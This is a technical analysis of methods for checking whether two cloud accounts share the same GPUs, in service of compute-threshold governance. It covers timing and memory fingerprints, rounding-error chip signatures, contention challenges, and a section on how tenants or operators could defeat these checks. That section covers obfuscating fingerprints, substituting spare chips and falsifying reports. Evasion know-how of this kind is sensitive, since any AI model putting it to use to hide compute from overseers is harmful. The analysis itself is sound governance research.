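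The confidence intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. A lower limit of 98.5% is about what 240 independent trials without an error would give, which matches the 240 pairs in 480 runs. But those runs come from only 24 chips. If one H200 in 50 had an unusually unstable fingerprint, there would be a 62% chance that none of the 24 had one. More runs on the same chips would narrow the interval further without reducing the chance of missing such chips.

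Keeping the best of several comparisons also makes false matches more likely, an effect that a nearest-neighbour test does not measure. With eight enrolled runs and two test runs, every pair of chips is compared 16 times. If a verifier applied a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million to each comparison, the rate for a pair of chips could be up to 16 times higher. Comparing all the chips in A with all those in B might then produce as many as 1,600 false matches instead of 100. The verifier would need a stricter threshold to compensate.

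Tee and Happel expect that distinguishing more GPUs will take more fingerprints from each one. Using several seeds should help, but it may help less than it would if the seeds were independent, because two chips whose multiprocessors happen to be alike would probably produce similar results for every seed. If the seeds were independent and two different chips had a 1% chance of matching on each, the chance of matching on three seeds would be one in a million.

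### Separating the chip from the session

Twenty runs of 2.9 seconds take 58 seconds, so Tee and Happel could have collected all the main data for a GPU in about a minute. They do not state how much time passed between runs. If the runs followed one another closely, the test fingerprints came from the same rental as the enrolled ones, with the same driver, at nearly the same temperature and perhaps with the program's data in the same part of memory. Some of the similarity between the fingerprints could come from these shared conditions and would disappear when the rental ended.

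The counter's position is one possible cause. The H200's second-level cache is divided into partitions, and some multiprocessors are closer to one partition than to another. If a new session placed the counter in a different part of the cache, different multiprocessors would be favored in the race, and the fingerprint could change even though the chip had not. Tee and Happel have published their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the runs in separate sessions.

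A session effect would distort both error rates. If A and B used the same chip in different sessions, their fingerprints would be further apart than the test suggests, and the verifier would miss matches. Different chips may also have looked more distinct in the test than they are because they were measured in different sessions. Their fingerprints would then be closer together under identical conditions, making a false match more likely.

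Measured accuracy can depend on how traces are divided into known examples and tests. For one set of volunteers' traces in DrawnApart, Laor and colleagues used a random 80% of each device's traces as known examples and the rest as tests, and the system identified the right device 23.3% of the time. Accuracy was only 9% when the known examples were each device's first ten collections and the tests came later. The researchers attribute the decline to having fewer known examples and to changes over time, but the results do not separate the two causes. Tee and Happel's method of dividing runs resembles the random split, which is the easier test.

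Restarts are a particular concern because they can change a chip's fingerprint. Accuracy dropped to 50.3% after Laor and colleagues restarted the ten computers with Intel HD 2500 graphics. Some computers kept a stable fingerprint, while others had fingerprints that changed significantly at every restart. If each of the ten had either kept its fingerprint or lost it completely, an accuracy of 50.3% would mean that about 45% had kept it, since guessing would identify the others a tenth of the time. At that rate, A and B would have about 4,500 matches after a restart if they shared all 10,000 chips. The verifier would still notice such a large overlap if false matches were rare, but it would miss more than half of the shared chips.

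A GPU fingerprint would be most useful to the verifier after a restart, because the hosts' old start times are gone by then. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether their fingerprint survives a restart.

A researcher could run such a test by measuring 1,000 H200s, restarting them, measuring them again, and moving some of them to other servers before a third measurement. Twenty runs on each chip would take about 16 accelerator-hours in total, and the restarts and repeat measurements would add little. A thousand chips form 499,500 pairs. If the comparisons were independent and none produced a false match, the rule of 3 would put the false-match rate below about six in a million. Separate clusters for A and B would then produce at most about 600 false matches, far fewer than the 10,000 true matches from a fully shared cluster. Persuading an operator to restart 125 servers and move accelerators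 between them would be harder than finding the computing time.

### Heat, power and load

GPUs continually adjust their clock speed to stay within temperature and power limits. A DrawnApart trace consists of times, so a change in speed affects every number in it. The order in which multiprocessors finish a race might be less affected. But a GPU's processing units and memory can run on separate clocks, and a change in only one could alter a multiprocessor's delay relative to the time it takes to reach the counter. The order would change first among multiprocessors that finish close together.

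The browser studies cover only a small part of the conditions in a data centre. Laor and colleagues found that temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C had no effect on their laboratory results, but they did not control the GPU's voltage. An accelerator can be far hotter during a training run than when idle, so this result is only weak evidence that a chip would give the same fingerprint when busy as when idle.

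The fingerprint may also depend partly on heat. When Laor and colleagues asked a committee of WebGL experts why DrawnApart works, the experts suggested two possible mechanisms besides differences in speed. Chips of one model may draw different amounts of power under the same load, as other researchers had found with identical processors, or they may respond differently to temperature. Either effect could distinguish chips under constant conditions, but the fingerprint would then depend partly on the server's cooling and power supply, so moving an accelerator could change it.

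Other work running on the chip is a more immediate problem. A race involves all the multiprocessors, so a training job that keeps some of them busy would delay some threads and not others. A tenant could pause its job for the three seconds that a run takes, but the verifier would need to be sure the job had really stopped. The chip would still be hot, which might help, because if the verifier always measured A and B immediately after a heavy job, their chips would be at similar temperatures.

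Tee and Happel suggest two other ways to deal with unstable fingerprints. The verifier could record each chip's fingerprint under a range of conditions, or work out how the fingerprint changes with conditions and correct for that. But recording more conditions multiplies the number of enrolled fingerprints and gives different chips more chances to match by accident.

### Age and software updates

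Transistors slow slightly over years of use, and may not all slow equally. If heavily used multiprocessors aged faster than the rest, the order of arrival in a race could gradually change. Nobody has tested this on data-centre GPUs with either DrawnApart or Tee and Happel's program. Laor and Oren left the effect of time to future work.

Some evidence that GPU fingerprints persist over time comes from consumer devices. Laor and colleagues measured 21 computers with Intel HD 4600 graphics for 24 days, closing and reopening the browser between measurements. In Chrome, accuracy declined slightly but stayed above chance throughout. In the 2026 version of the study, they tracked volunteers' devices for longer, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Fingerprints from different devices scored 0.09 on average. A device's later fingerprints scored far higher than that against its first one for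 over 130 days, although the scores slowly drifted down.

A 90-day training run would fit within that period. But most pairs of volunteers' devices differed in graphics chip or software as well as in manufacturing variation, so an average of 0.09 is easy to beat. Two H200s would be more alike, so the drift that Laor and colleagues observed could be too small to make a chip look like a different model but large enough to make it look like another chip of the same model.

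Software updates can affect fingerprinting more than months of use, as the drop in accuracy after a Chrome update showed. Training the classifier on traces from both versions restored its accuracy to about 90%. In the extended study, browser updates also reduced the similarity of volunteers' fingerprints, though only slightly on average. Tee and Happel's program doesn't use a browser, so browser updates don't affect it. But an update to NVIDIA's driver, or to the software that translates the program for the chip, could change how the delay function runs.

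The verifier can control some of this by supplying an already translated program and requiring both accounts to use the same driver version. If A's measurements are from an earlier version, the verifier could rerun the program on a few known chips with both versions to see how much the update changed their fingerprints.

### Shared and partitioned chips

Tee and Happel's test does not show what happens when two customers share an H200. The answer depends on how the operator divides it.

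With time-slicing, each account can run the race on the whole chip, but the other account's turns may interrupt it many times. On some NVIDIA chips, the clock that a program reads stops during interruptions. Because the race records order rather than time, it could tolerate pauses if all the multiprocessors stopped and restarted together. But the other account's program may leave different data in the cache, which could change how quickly each multiprocessor reaches the counter after a pause. The two accounts' fingerprints might still match, but with more noise than in Tee and Happel's results.

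If the operator partitions the chip instead, A's race would measure one part and B's another, so their fingerprints would not match even though both accounts were using the same accelerator at the same time. A verifier who had enrolled a fingerprint of the whole chip could not easily compare it with either part's, because a race among a seventh of the multiprocessors produces a different list.

Partitioning therefore creates false non-matches that greater accuracy would not remove. The verifier could still detect partitioning by running a program that counts multiprocessors and measures memory, since a partition has fewer multiprocessors and less memory than a whole H200. Accounts that train large models have little reason to rent partitions, so the verifier would need an explanation if it found any in A or B.

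An operator who sold the same chips twice would probably use time-slicing, because each account would then seem to have a complete accelerator. Time-slicing is also the sharing method under which the accounts' fingerprints could match.

### Memory as a fingerprint

Accelerators vary in their memory as well as their processing units. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away faster in some cells than in others. *FPHammer* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this variation to identify personal computers. Its program reads certain rows of memory very rapidly, which speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows until some bits flip, an effect known as Rowhammer.

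The fingerprint is the set of places where bits flipped, each given by its bank, row and column. To compare two fingerprints, the program can divide the number of places found in both by the number found in at least one. If 80 places are in both and 100 are in at least one, the similarity is 0.8. Li and colleagues report that they could still identify a computer after someone changed its network addresses or reinstalled its operating system. They tested how reliable and distinctive the fingerprints were on two memory modules of one design, which is too few to estimate a false match rate.

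Applying this to A and B would be difficult. Li and colleagues assume memory without error correction, but data-centre machines normally have memory that detects and repairs single flipped bits. A provider would also be right to object to Rowhammer, an attack technique that deliberately corrupts memory. Finally, Li and colleagues concluded that their fingerprint depended on the whole computer, not just the memory module, so moving a module could change it.

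Memory can also be fingerprinted without hammering it, by letting its charges decay. Ordinary memory needs a controller to refresh these charges many times a second. Cloud customers can rent field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures. A customer with enough control over an FPGA can stop refreshing its attached memory for a while and then check which bits have decayed. The pattern depends on the memory cells themselves, so the customer can use it to recognise the same board in a later rental.

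The GPU equivalent would be attractive because an H200's main memory is in the same package as its processor, so the two would move between servers together. But a customer renting a GPU cannot normally switch off memory refresh, which the chip's memory controller carries out. The manufacturer or the operator would have to provide a way, and the verifier would then be relying on software that one of them controls.

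## Chip-model signatures and simultaneous timing challenges

The timings used to fingerprint a GPU shift with heat, load and software. The numerical results of a calculation are much more stable, and a tenant can read them without a clock, but can learn only the GPU's model from them. A verifier can also test accounts without identifying their chips, by loading accounts A and B at the same time and checking whether they slow each other down.

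### Why the order of addition changes a result

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU divides a long sum among many processing units and then combines their partial sums. The software library selects the routine that determines how the sum is divided, and its selection varies with the GPU model and matrix size. Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, also differ between models. The same small calculation gives 0 on the tensor cores of an NVIDIA L40S and 0.002 on those of an A100.

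Most of these differences repeat exactly, even though they look like noise. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a GPU that repeatedly multiplies the same matrices gets the same answer to the last bit. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, by Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, compared 75 combinations of hardware and software and found that the same image-recognition network gave different results on different platforms, and sometimes on different runs on one platform.

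Atomic additions can cause the variation between runs because threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two common programs for running language models give repeatable results as long as they avoid atomic operations, so someone who knows the exact setup can reproduce an output bit for bit.

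Some changes of setup do not affect the numerical results, including processing more prompts together while a language model reads its input, running several streams of work on one GPU, and dividing the model's layers among more GPUs. Storing the model's weights in a different number format does change the results, as does using a different algorithm for attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another. A verifier can detect both of these changes even when it repeats the calculation on another model of GPU, but the difference between the GPUs then hides smaller changes in the order of addition.

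A second workload does not change the results of the first, so account A's numbers would probably look the same whether or not account B was using the same chip.

### Products that share a signature

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) uses rounding errors to make an AI model unusable on unapproved hardware. A program runs fixed random data through a small network, first one copy of the data and then batches of several copies. Every copy would produce the same output in exact arithmetic, but on a GPU the outputs differ slightly because the library may switch routines as the batch grows. The program adds up the differences for each batch size and hashes the list of sums into a short code that changes completely if any sum changes.

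The code was the same on different GPUs of one model running the same software. Clifford and colleagues write that it differs between models, but in their results the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti share one code, and the L40S and RTX 6000 Ada share another. Within each group, the GPUs use the same chip design with the same number of active multiprocessors, so the library probably selects the same routines for all of them.

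The software also affects the code. An H100 NVL produced one code with version 1.13 of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and a different one with version 2.2 and a newer release of NVIDIA's CUDA software. If account A ran the older software and account B ran the newer, a single chip would look like two different models.

Clifford and colleagues also counted the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. This signature is even less specific. With the newer software, the L40S, RTX 4080 and RTX 6000 Ada all gave the same count, and the H100 NVL gave the same count as a GH200.

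Rounding errors cannot distinguish many products because a single operation has few possible results. Clifford and colleagues cite a finding by Schlögl and colleagues that a convolution, a basic step in image recognition, produced at most four different results across platforms, which gives at most two bits of information. Each additional convolution adds less than two bits because a platform that uses a certain routine for one convolution is likely to use it for others.

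### Identifying the GPU behind an online service

A customer who pays for answers from a model running on H100s has no easy way to check that the provider isn't using cheaper chips. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried two methods of identifying the chips from the answers alone.

The first method searches for inputs on which two platforms disagree. It starts with an ordinary picture and makes small changes that push their outputs apart, until one platform labels the picture a cat and the other a dog. The customer then sends the picture to the service and checks which label comes back. The second method uses ordinary inputs. It splits the score that the model gives each possible answer into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of each platform.

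When the researchers had their own copy of the model, they distinguished real GPUs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without a copy, their best results were about three times as good as random guessing. A verifier of A and B could supply the model, so the higher figures are the relevant ones, but they come from closed-set tests. At 83.9% accuracy, about one answer in six is wrong, so the verifier should not act on a single mismatch.

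### What a match or a mismatch shows

If A and B both rent H200s, their signatures will match whether or not they share chips, so a match should not change the verifier's estimate of whether they do.

A mismatch is more useful than a match. If both accounts run the same program with the same libraries on the same data, and repeated runs consistently give a different code for each account, the two chips are different models and so cannot be the same chip. This can refute a claim that two sets of hardware are identical.

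In mixed fleets, signatures can also put an upper limit on the number of chips two accounts share. Suppose account A has 6,000 chips of one model and 4,000 of another, and account B has 9,000 of the first and 1,000 of the second. They can share at most 6,000 chips of the first model and 1,000 of the second, so at least 3,000 of A's chips are not in B. The verifier can work this out without distinguishing between chips of the same model.

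Signatures can also help check P, the peak speed in the formula for total computing, since P depends on the chip model. But a matching signature does not prove that a GPU of that model did the work. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary processor can reproduce an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly. Cankaya did the same for language models across several types of NVIDIA GPU, using only software. An ordinary processor would be far slower than the GPU it imitates, so a verifier who relies on signatures should also set a time limit.

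### Loading both accounts at once

A contention test checks whether two programs compete for the same hardware. Suppose a task requires W operations and a chip completes R operations per second. Account A, running alone on the chip, finishes the task in W/R seconds. If account B starts an identical task on the same chip at the same moment and the chip divides its time equally, each task runs at R/2 and takes 2W/R. On separate chips, each task still takes W/R.

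The operator's method of sharing determines what the verifier sees:

| Arrangement | Time for A's task alone | Time for A's task with B loaded | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | W/R | W/R | 1 |
| One chip, turns given to whoever has work | W/R | 2W/R | 2 |
| One chip, a fixed half for each account | 2W/R | 2W/R | 1 |
| One chip, B's task queued until A's is finished | W/R | W/R for A, 2W/R for B | 1 for A, 2 for B |

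Fixed halves could be two partitions of the chip, or time slots that the scheduler keeps for an account even when the account has nothing to run. Loading B then does not slow A, so a verifier who looks only for a slowdown will miss the sharing. But A's task always takes twice as long as it would on a whole chip, so the verifier can detect the sharing by comparing the time with the known speed of that chip model. If the accounts share the chip through a queue instead, the verifier has to time both accounts.

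The verifier can also compare the results with the chip's rated speed to estimate more directly how many chips the accounts use. If A and B together complete only as much work in a minute as 10,000 H200s could, the verifier has evidence of only 10,000 chips, however the operator divided them. If both accounts run at full speed at the same time, they cannot be sharing chips, provided the work ran on the hardware they rent. Low speed is harder to interpret, because overheating, a power limit or another customer's program could also cause it.

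The two tasks must together need more than the chip's full capacity. If A's task needs a fraction a of that capacity and B's needs a fraction b, neither has to slow down until a + b exceeds 1, so two tasks that each use 40% of a chip could run side by side at full speed. The tasks must also use the same part of the chip, because a program that mostly waits for memory may hardly slow one that mostly multiplies matrices.

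Timing matters too. If B starts d seconds after A, A has the chip to itself for d seconds and finishes after

2W/R − d.

A delay of half a second would reduce the slowdown of a task that takes one second alone from 2× to 1.5×. For a task that takes 60 seconds alone, it would reduce the slowdown only to 1.99×. With long tasks, the verifier therefore doesn't need to synchronise thousands of machines precisely.

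### Contention tests on public clouds

*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used contention to find virtual machines that shared a server at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One virtual machine repeatedly performed atomic operations on data that straddled two blocks of the processor's cache. Each operation made the processor briefly lock the server's memory bus, slowing every program that needed main memory. The other virtual machine timed 10,000 memory reads to detect the slowdown.

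On the researchers' own servers, the reads took about 3.5 times as long when the first machine was active. The slowdown was almost as large when the two programs ran on separate processors in one server, so the test can show that they share a server but not that they share an accelerator.

Other customers' programs also use the memory bus, and a burst of activity could look like a match. To guard against this, the researchers took ten measurements with the interfering program running and ten without, alternating between the two. They declared a match only if both the mean and the median time rose past a threshold. At Amazon and Google, a threshold of twice the normal time clearly separated co-located pairs from the rest. They used 1.5 times for Microsoft, where results on servers with AMD processors were very sensitive to the exact threshold.

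The study found no false matches, but it checked by repeating the same tests on pairs that had already matched. If something other than co-location had consistently slowed a pair, the repeat test could have produced the same false match. A better check would compare the matches with results from an independent method, such as comparing the hosts' start times.

The researchers also tested a target that did not cooperate, a group of three web servers behind a load balancer. When they interfered with one server's memory, the average response time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds. With nine servers, the effect was too weak to use. The effect also stopped growing at 750 to 1,000 simultaneous users, because the load balancer's network connection limited the response time. A verifier who timed B's ordinary training steps could miss contention for the same reason if the network between the GPUs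 limited training speed. The verifier would do better to run its own task in both accounts.

### Finding the shared chips in a large cluster

Testing pairs one by one takes too long for large clusters, since even forty virtual machines form 780 pairs. Varadarajan and colleagues saved time by testing pairs in parallel, with no machine in two tests at once, and then retesting the apparent matches separately. This cut the average time per pair on one cloud from 46.3 to 2.4 seconds. At that rate, testing the 100 million pairs of chips in A and B would still take more than seven years.

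Loading every chip in B at once while timing every chip in A would show within minutes which of A's chips have a competitor, because those chips would slow down. To identify each competitor, the verifier could number B's chips from 1 to 10,000 in 14-digit binary. In round 1 it would load only the chips whose first digit is 1, in round 2 only those whose second digit is 1, and so on. A chip in A that slowed down only in rounds 3 and 14 would be competing with the chip numbered 00100000000001.

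Fourteen rounds would therefore be enough to pair off all the shared chips. One wrong reading would point to the wrong chip, so the verifier should repeat the rounds or add a few check digits. Because the method does not compare chips for similarity, it avoids the false matches that arise when thousands of chips have similar fingerprints. It assumes that an operator keeps each account on the same chips for all 14 rounds. Chips in the same server may also slow each other slightly by competing for power or cooling, but this slowdown should be much less than a factor of two.

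Nobody has published a test of this kind on two accounts sharing a data-centre accelerator. The closest experiments measured how AI programs slow down a challenge running on the same GPU.

### Four challenges for a GPU

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes four challenges that a verifier could send to a GPU without trusting the chip or its host. For each, the verifier sends unpredictable data, checks the answer, and measures how long the GPU took to return it. The researchers ran the challenges on an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, and on an H100.

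**Hash puzzles.** The GPU has to find an input for which a hash function gives a result below a target. It can only keep guessing, and each guess succeeds with a small probability p. If the GPU makes r guesses per second, the average time to a solution is

1/(rp).

Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so a single solving time is weak evidence of a chip's speed. The standard deviation is as large as the average, and a shared chip will often solve a puzzle faster than an unshared one by chance. The researchers recommend at least 20 solutions. With 20, a cut-off at 1.4 times the total time expected of an unshared chip would wrongly flag about 5% of unshared chips (nearly 500 in every 10,000) and miss about 8% of chips running at half speed. With 100 solutions, both error rates would fall to about 0.03%.

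On the T4, the researchers collected 300 solutions while the GPU was otherwise idle, 300 while it also ran a small language model that used 2 GB of its memory, and 300 while it ran a larger model that used 9 GB. The small model caused a moderate delay and the larger one a longer one. The puzzles need a lot of memory as well as processing, so they competed with the language model for both.

In a sequential delay challenge, the GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this T times. Each step uses the previous result, so additional processors cannot shorten the sequence. A short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the work. The GPU runs many sequences in parallel to keep its processing units busy.

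Solving times varied far less than for the hash puzzles and rose almost in proportion to T, so a verifier could detect a slowdown with fewer measurements. But the squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose units, whereas most of a large model's computation runs on the tensor cores. In the experiments, the delay depended on which units the competing language model used, so this challenge could underestimate how heavily a training job uses the GPU.

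**Matrix multiplication.** The third challenge tests the tensor cores directly. The GPU multiplies two random matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 70 trillion operations, and hashes the product. As with the hash puzzles, it repeats this with new matrices until a hash falls below the target. The verifier can check that C = A × B without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less work. Each check misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the researchers' five checks together would miss one at most 1 time in 32.

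Rounding errors can make A(Bv) and Cv differ slightly even when the GPU has computed correctly, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance or use whole-number arithmetic. On the H100, larger language models again caused longer delays. Since matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the operations in a large language model, this challenge is probably the best of the four for detecting a second training job.

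The last challenge tests memory residency, meaning whether certain data are still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it sends a fresh number, and the GPU has to calculate a hash by reading the stored data in an order nobody could have predicted. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch them over a slower connection.

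In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory, and the two groups of times did not overlap. The researchers then ran language models on the same GPU. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit alongside the stored data, so part of the data moved to the host and the answers came back late.

A verifier could adapt this to A and B by storing 60 GB of data in each account at the same time. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so a shared chip could not hold both sets. One account would have to answer late, even if the operator's scheduler hid every other sign of contention. If the operator had given each account a fixed half of the memory, the 60 GB would not fit.

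### Use is not identity

All four challenges measure how busy a GPU is. A late answer from account A shows that another program was using the chip, but not whose it was. It could be a training job run by A itself, by account B, or by a third customer. The researchers mention detecting hidden GPU sharing as a possible application but did not test it. To link a delay in A to account B, the verifier has to switch B's load on and off and check whether A's speed changes in step.

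The researchers did not set thresholds or measure false positive and false negative rates, and they reported most of the delays only in charts. The competing programs were language models answering prompts, not training jobs. The researchers also did not measure how partitioning a GPU affects the challenges.

### The cost of a simultaneous challenge

A verifier can fix the duration of a challenge and count how much work each GPU completes. A 60-second challenge on 10,000 GPUs uses about 167 GPU-hours. Running it on both accounts at once adds 333 GPU-hours to their combined bills, even if they share every chip and the hardware runs for only 167 GPU-hours. Matching the shared chips between the accounts in 14 rounds would take about 2,300 GPU-hours in account A and roughly half as many in B.

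These are small amounts for a large training run. One 60-second challenge a day for 90 days would take 15,000 GPU-hours, or 0.07% of an account's 21.6 million. The interruption may take more GPU time than the challenge itself. GPUs that train one model together have to keep in step, so pausing a few can hold up all the rest. If the job has to save its state, clear the memory and reload it afterwards, a one-minute test could stop the cluster for much longer.

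The memory test avoids most of this because it can run alongside other work. Over ten minutes of testing, it barely affected power consumption or the language model's speed, whereas the continuous challenges noticeably increased power consumption and slowed the model. But the memory test permanently occupied 60 GB of the GPU's memory, and few developers would give up three quarters of an H100's memory during training.

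A verifier could instead challenge a random sample of GPUs from only one account, A, while loading all of B. If the accounts share all their chips, every sampled GPU will slow down, so even 30 GPUs would be enough to detect the sharing. If they share 3,000 of the 10,000, about nine of the 30 should slow down. The verifier still has to load all of B because it does not know in advance which of B's chips to load.

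### Only while both accounts are running

Contention cannot reveal successive sharing. If B takes over A's chips on day 91, nothing in A competes with B's challenge, so B's GPUs run at full speed. Fingerprints of individual GPUs could in principle reveal the handover, because the verifier can keep A's measurements and compare them with B's.

A challenge can detect concurrent sharing only during the minutes in which it runs, so the verifier would need to repeat it at random times. If the accounts shared all their chips half the time, each challenge would have a 50% chance of detecting the sharing, and the chance that ten independent challenges would all miss it would be about one in 1,000.

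## Deliberate deception, and the comparison with cryptographic keys

Most of the experiments described so far measured hardware whose owners had no reason to interfere, but a verifier of A and B can't assume that. If the accounts' owner has split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold, or the operator has sold the same accelerators twice, at least one of them would benefit from a false result.

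### Impersonation and obfuscation

A deceiver can try to make one chip look like another, which is impersonation, or make one chip look like two, which is obfuscation. Hardware authentication mostly guards against impersonation. Tee and Happel, for example, want to catch an owner who moves a chip to a forbidden location and leaves a decoy behind. The decoy has to give the same responses as the missing chip, and they designed their scheme to make this as hard as possible.

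Hiding shared accelerators is much easier than imitating a fingerprint, because it takes only obfuscation. Suppose A and B use the same 10,000 chips and the verifier has no earlier record of them. The deceiver only has to make each chip's fingerprint in B differ from its fingerprint in A, and almost any change would work. Running other work on the chip during the test might add enough noise.

The verifier can detect crude noise, though, by measuring each chip in A twice with the same seed. An honest chip's two fingerprints should usually match, but those of a chip that gives random answers will not. The verifier then knows that the test has failed, but not whether the accounts use different chips. A more careful deceiver would distort the answers consistently within each account, but differently in A and in B. Every chip would then look stable, and the verifier would wrongly count 20,000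 chips. Tee and Happel's security conditions do not cover this case, because a decoy that gives a wrong answer has already failed their test.

A tenant or operator can also refuse to run the program. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors can presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or can define the refusal itself as a violation. A similar rule could cover unusable measurements, but it would also punish honest operators whose chips' fingerprints change after a restart.

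An operator might instead want A and B to look like the same 10,000 chips when they use 20,000, which would halve the compute that the verifier counts. Unpredictable seeds do not prevent this kind of impersonation, because A's chips can run the test for both accounts while B's are left out. Before lowering its total because of a match, the verifier would therefore also need evidence that no other chips exist, such as a building inspection or a record of power consumption.

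### What a register of chips changes

Enrolment would make obfuscation as hard as impersonation. If the authorities measured every chip before its sale, each chip in B should match an entry in their register, and any fingerprint without a match would fail the check. To pass off 10,000 shared chips as 20,000, the operator would have to reproduce the responses of 10,000 other registered chips.

Noise can still hide a small number of disguised chips. If 5% of honest measurements fail, a cluster of 10,000 chips will produce about 500 failures, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the failures are independent. An operator who disguised 40 chips would raise the count by less than two standard deviations. Retesting the failures with a new seed would leave about 25 honest chips that failed twice, so 40 disguised chips would then be noticeable. But retesting won't help if the same honest chips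 fail every time because their fingerprints have changed.

A large register also creates more chances for an accidental match. With a million entries and a false match rate of one in a million per entry, a meaningless fingerprint has a 63% chance of matching at least one entry. The verifier can reduce this to one in a million by making the operator name each chip before the challenge, then comparing the answer with that chip's entry alone.

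At least part of the register has to be secret, because it contains the seeds that the verifier plans to use. An owner who obtained them could record a chip's responses before moving it. Chips sold before enrolment began would have no entry, so an operator with old stock would have an innocent explanation for an unrecognised fingerprint. For those chips, the verifier could only compare A directly with B, which would make obfuscation easy again.

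### What tenants, operators and owners can alter

How much a deceiver can interfere depends on which parts of the system it controls:

| Measurement | Tenant | Operator, through the hypervisor | Owner with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock skew | Can change its own software clock | Can supply a corrected or altered clock | Can also replace the crystal |
| Host's start time | Can report a false reading | Can usually shift the counter, and can restart the host | Can also change the host's built-in software |
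| GPU fingerprint | Can report a false list or run other work during the test | Can interrupt the test or assign a different GPU | Can also change the chip's cooling, power or clock speed |
| Slowdown under load | Can do less work than the verifier asked for | Can fix each account's share of the chip | Can also bring in spare chips |

A tenant mainly controls what its own programs report. If the verifier asks accounts A and B to run a measuring program and send back the results, the owner of both accounts can falsify the results without the operator's help. An honest operator could expose this by sharing its records, which is one reason for the verifier to request those records even when it also has fingerprints.

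The operator decides which chip answers each challenge. Suppose A and B share all their chips and the verifier challenges 300 of B's at a time. With 300 spare chips, the operator could answer every challenge with hardware that is not in A. But the same 300 fingerprints would keep reappearing under different names, so the verifier should compare B's chips with one another as well as with A's. If the verifier challenged all 10,000 of B's chips at once, the operator would need 10,000 spares to do this.

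Confidential virtual machines remove some of these powers. The operator cannot alter their memory, and with SecureTSC it also cannot change the timestamp counter after launch. The hardware can also sign a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded, which would show that a tenant had not replaced the verifier's program. But the fingerprint would then depend on a cryptographic key, and avoiding such keys was the main reason for using fingerprints.

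An owner with physical access can do everything an operator can, and can also take the hardware apart. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, non-state groups and states as adversaries. He argues that hardware used for governance need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, and compares this to the standard for international nuclear inspections. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want protection against well-resourced physical attacks, potentially including attacks by states. A changed fingerprint is weak evidence of tampering, because heat, a restart or a new driver could also change the measurement.

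### Conditions for a trustworthy challenge

Tee and Happel list conditions that a GPU fingerprint must meet before anyone can rely on it to catch a decoy. Their experiments test only some of them:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chip answers consistently, and different chips answer differently | The test on 24 H200s supports this, but did not cover restarts, transport or a range of temperatures |
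| The answer depends on the seed | The test of 16 seeds on eight GPUs supports this |
| The owner cannot guess the seeds or try them all | This depends on how the verifier chooses them |
| The run time is stable | Tee and Happel give a run time of about 2.9 seconds, but not how much it varies |
| The owner cannot produce the answer faster | No test |
| The owner cannot produce the answer without the chip | No test |

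The condition on seeds is easy to meet. A GPU that did nothing else for a year could record answers to about 11 million seeds, while a 64-bit seed has 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values. But if the verifier enrols only 1,000 seeds per chip, keeping those seeds secret matters far more than the number of possible values.

Run time matters because an owner could use any spare time to relay the challenge to a chip somewhere else. Even if the original program always took exactly 2.9 seconds, an owner could gain spare time by rewriting it to run faster or by raising the chip's clock speed. In a comparison of A and B, a few per cent of extra speed would not hide a shared chip. If the verifier challenges both accounts at once and expects each answer within three seconds, one chip would need nearly six seconds to answer for both.

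The hardest condition to establish is that the owner cannot produce the answers without the chip. It has to hold even if the owner has the program and knows how other GPUs answered the same seed. An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors. If the order in which they reach the shared counter depends mainly on a fixed delay for each one, an owner could predict the answers to new seeds after estimating only 132 numbers. If the multiprocessors affect one another in complicated ways, prediction could be far harder. Tee and Happel expect that settling the question will take several rounds of attempts to break the program, and that inside knowledge of the chip's design would help greatly.

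They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that breaking one would not be enough and owners would have to worry about programs they had not yet seen. A secret program would still need enrolled answers, so the authorities would have to run it on every chip before sale without revealing it. Having many programs also does nothing against obfuscation, because a deceiver who adds noise to one race can add noise to all of them.

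### Records, serial numbers and signed statements

A verifier may have simpler ways than fingerprinting to find out whether A and B share chips, such as checking the provider's records. Ansari rates the collection of billing and hardware records as already deployable, and checks on customers' identities as feasible in the near term. The identity checks would cover who ultimately owns a company, so they could connect A with B even if the accounts shared no chips. Like billing records, though, they would help little if the provider colluded with its customer. A reported serial number proves nothing by itself, but it would be useful in a register as a claim for the verifier to test.

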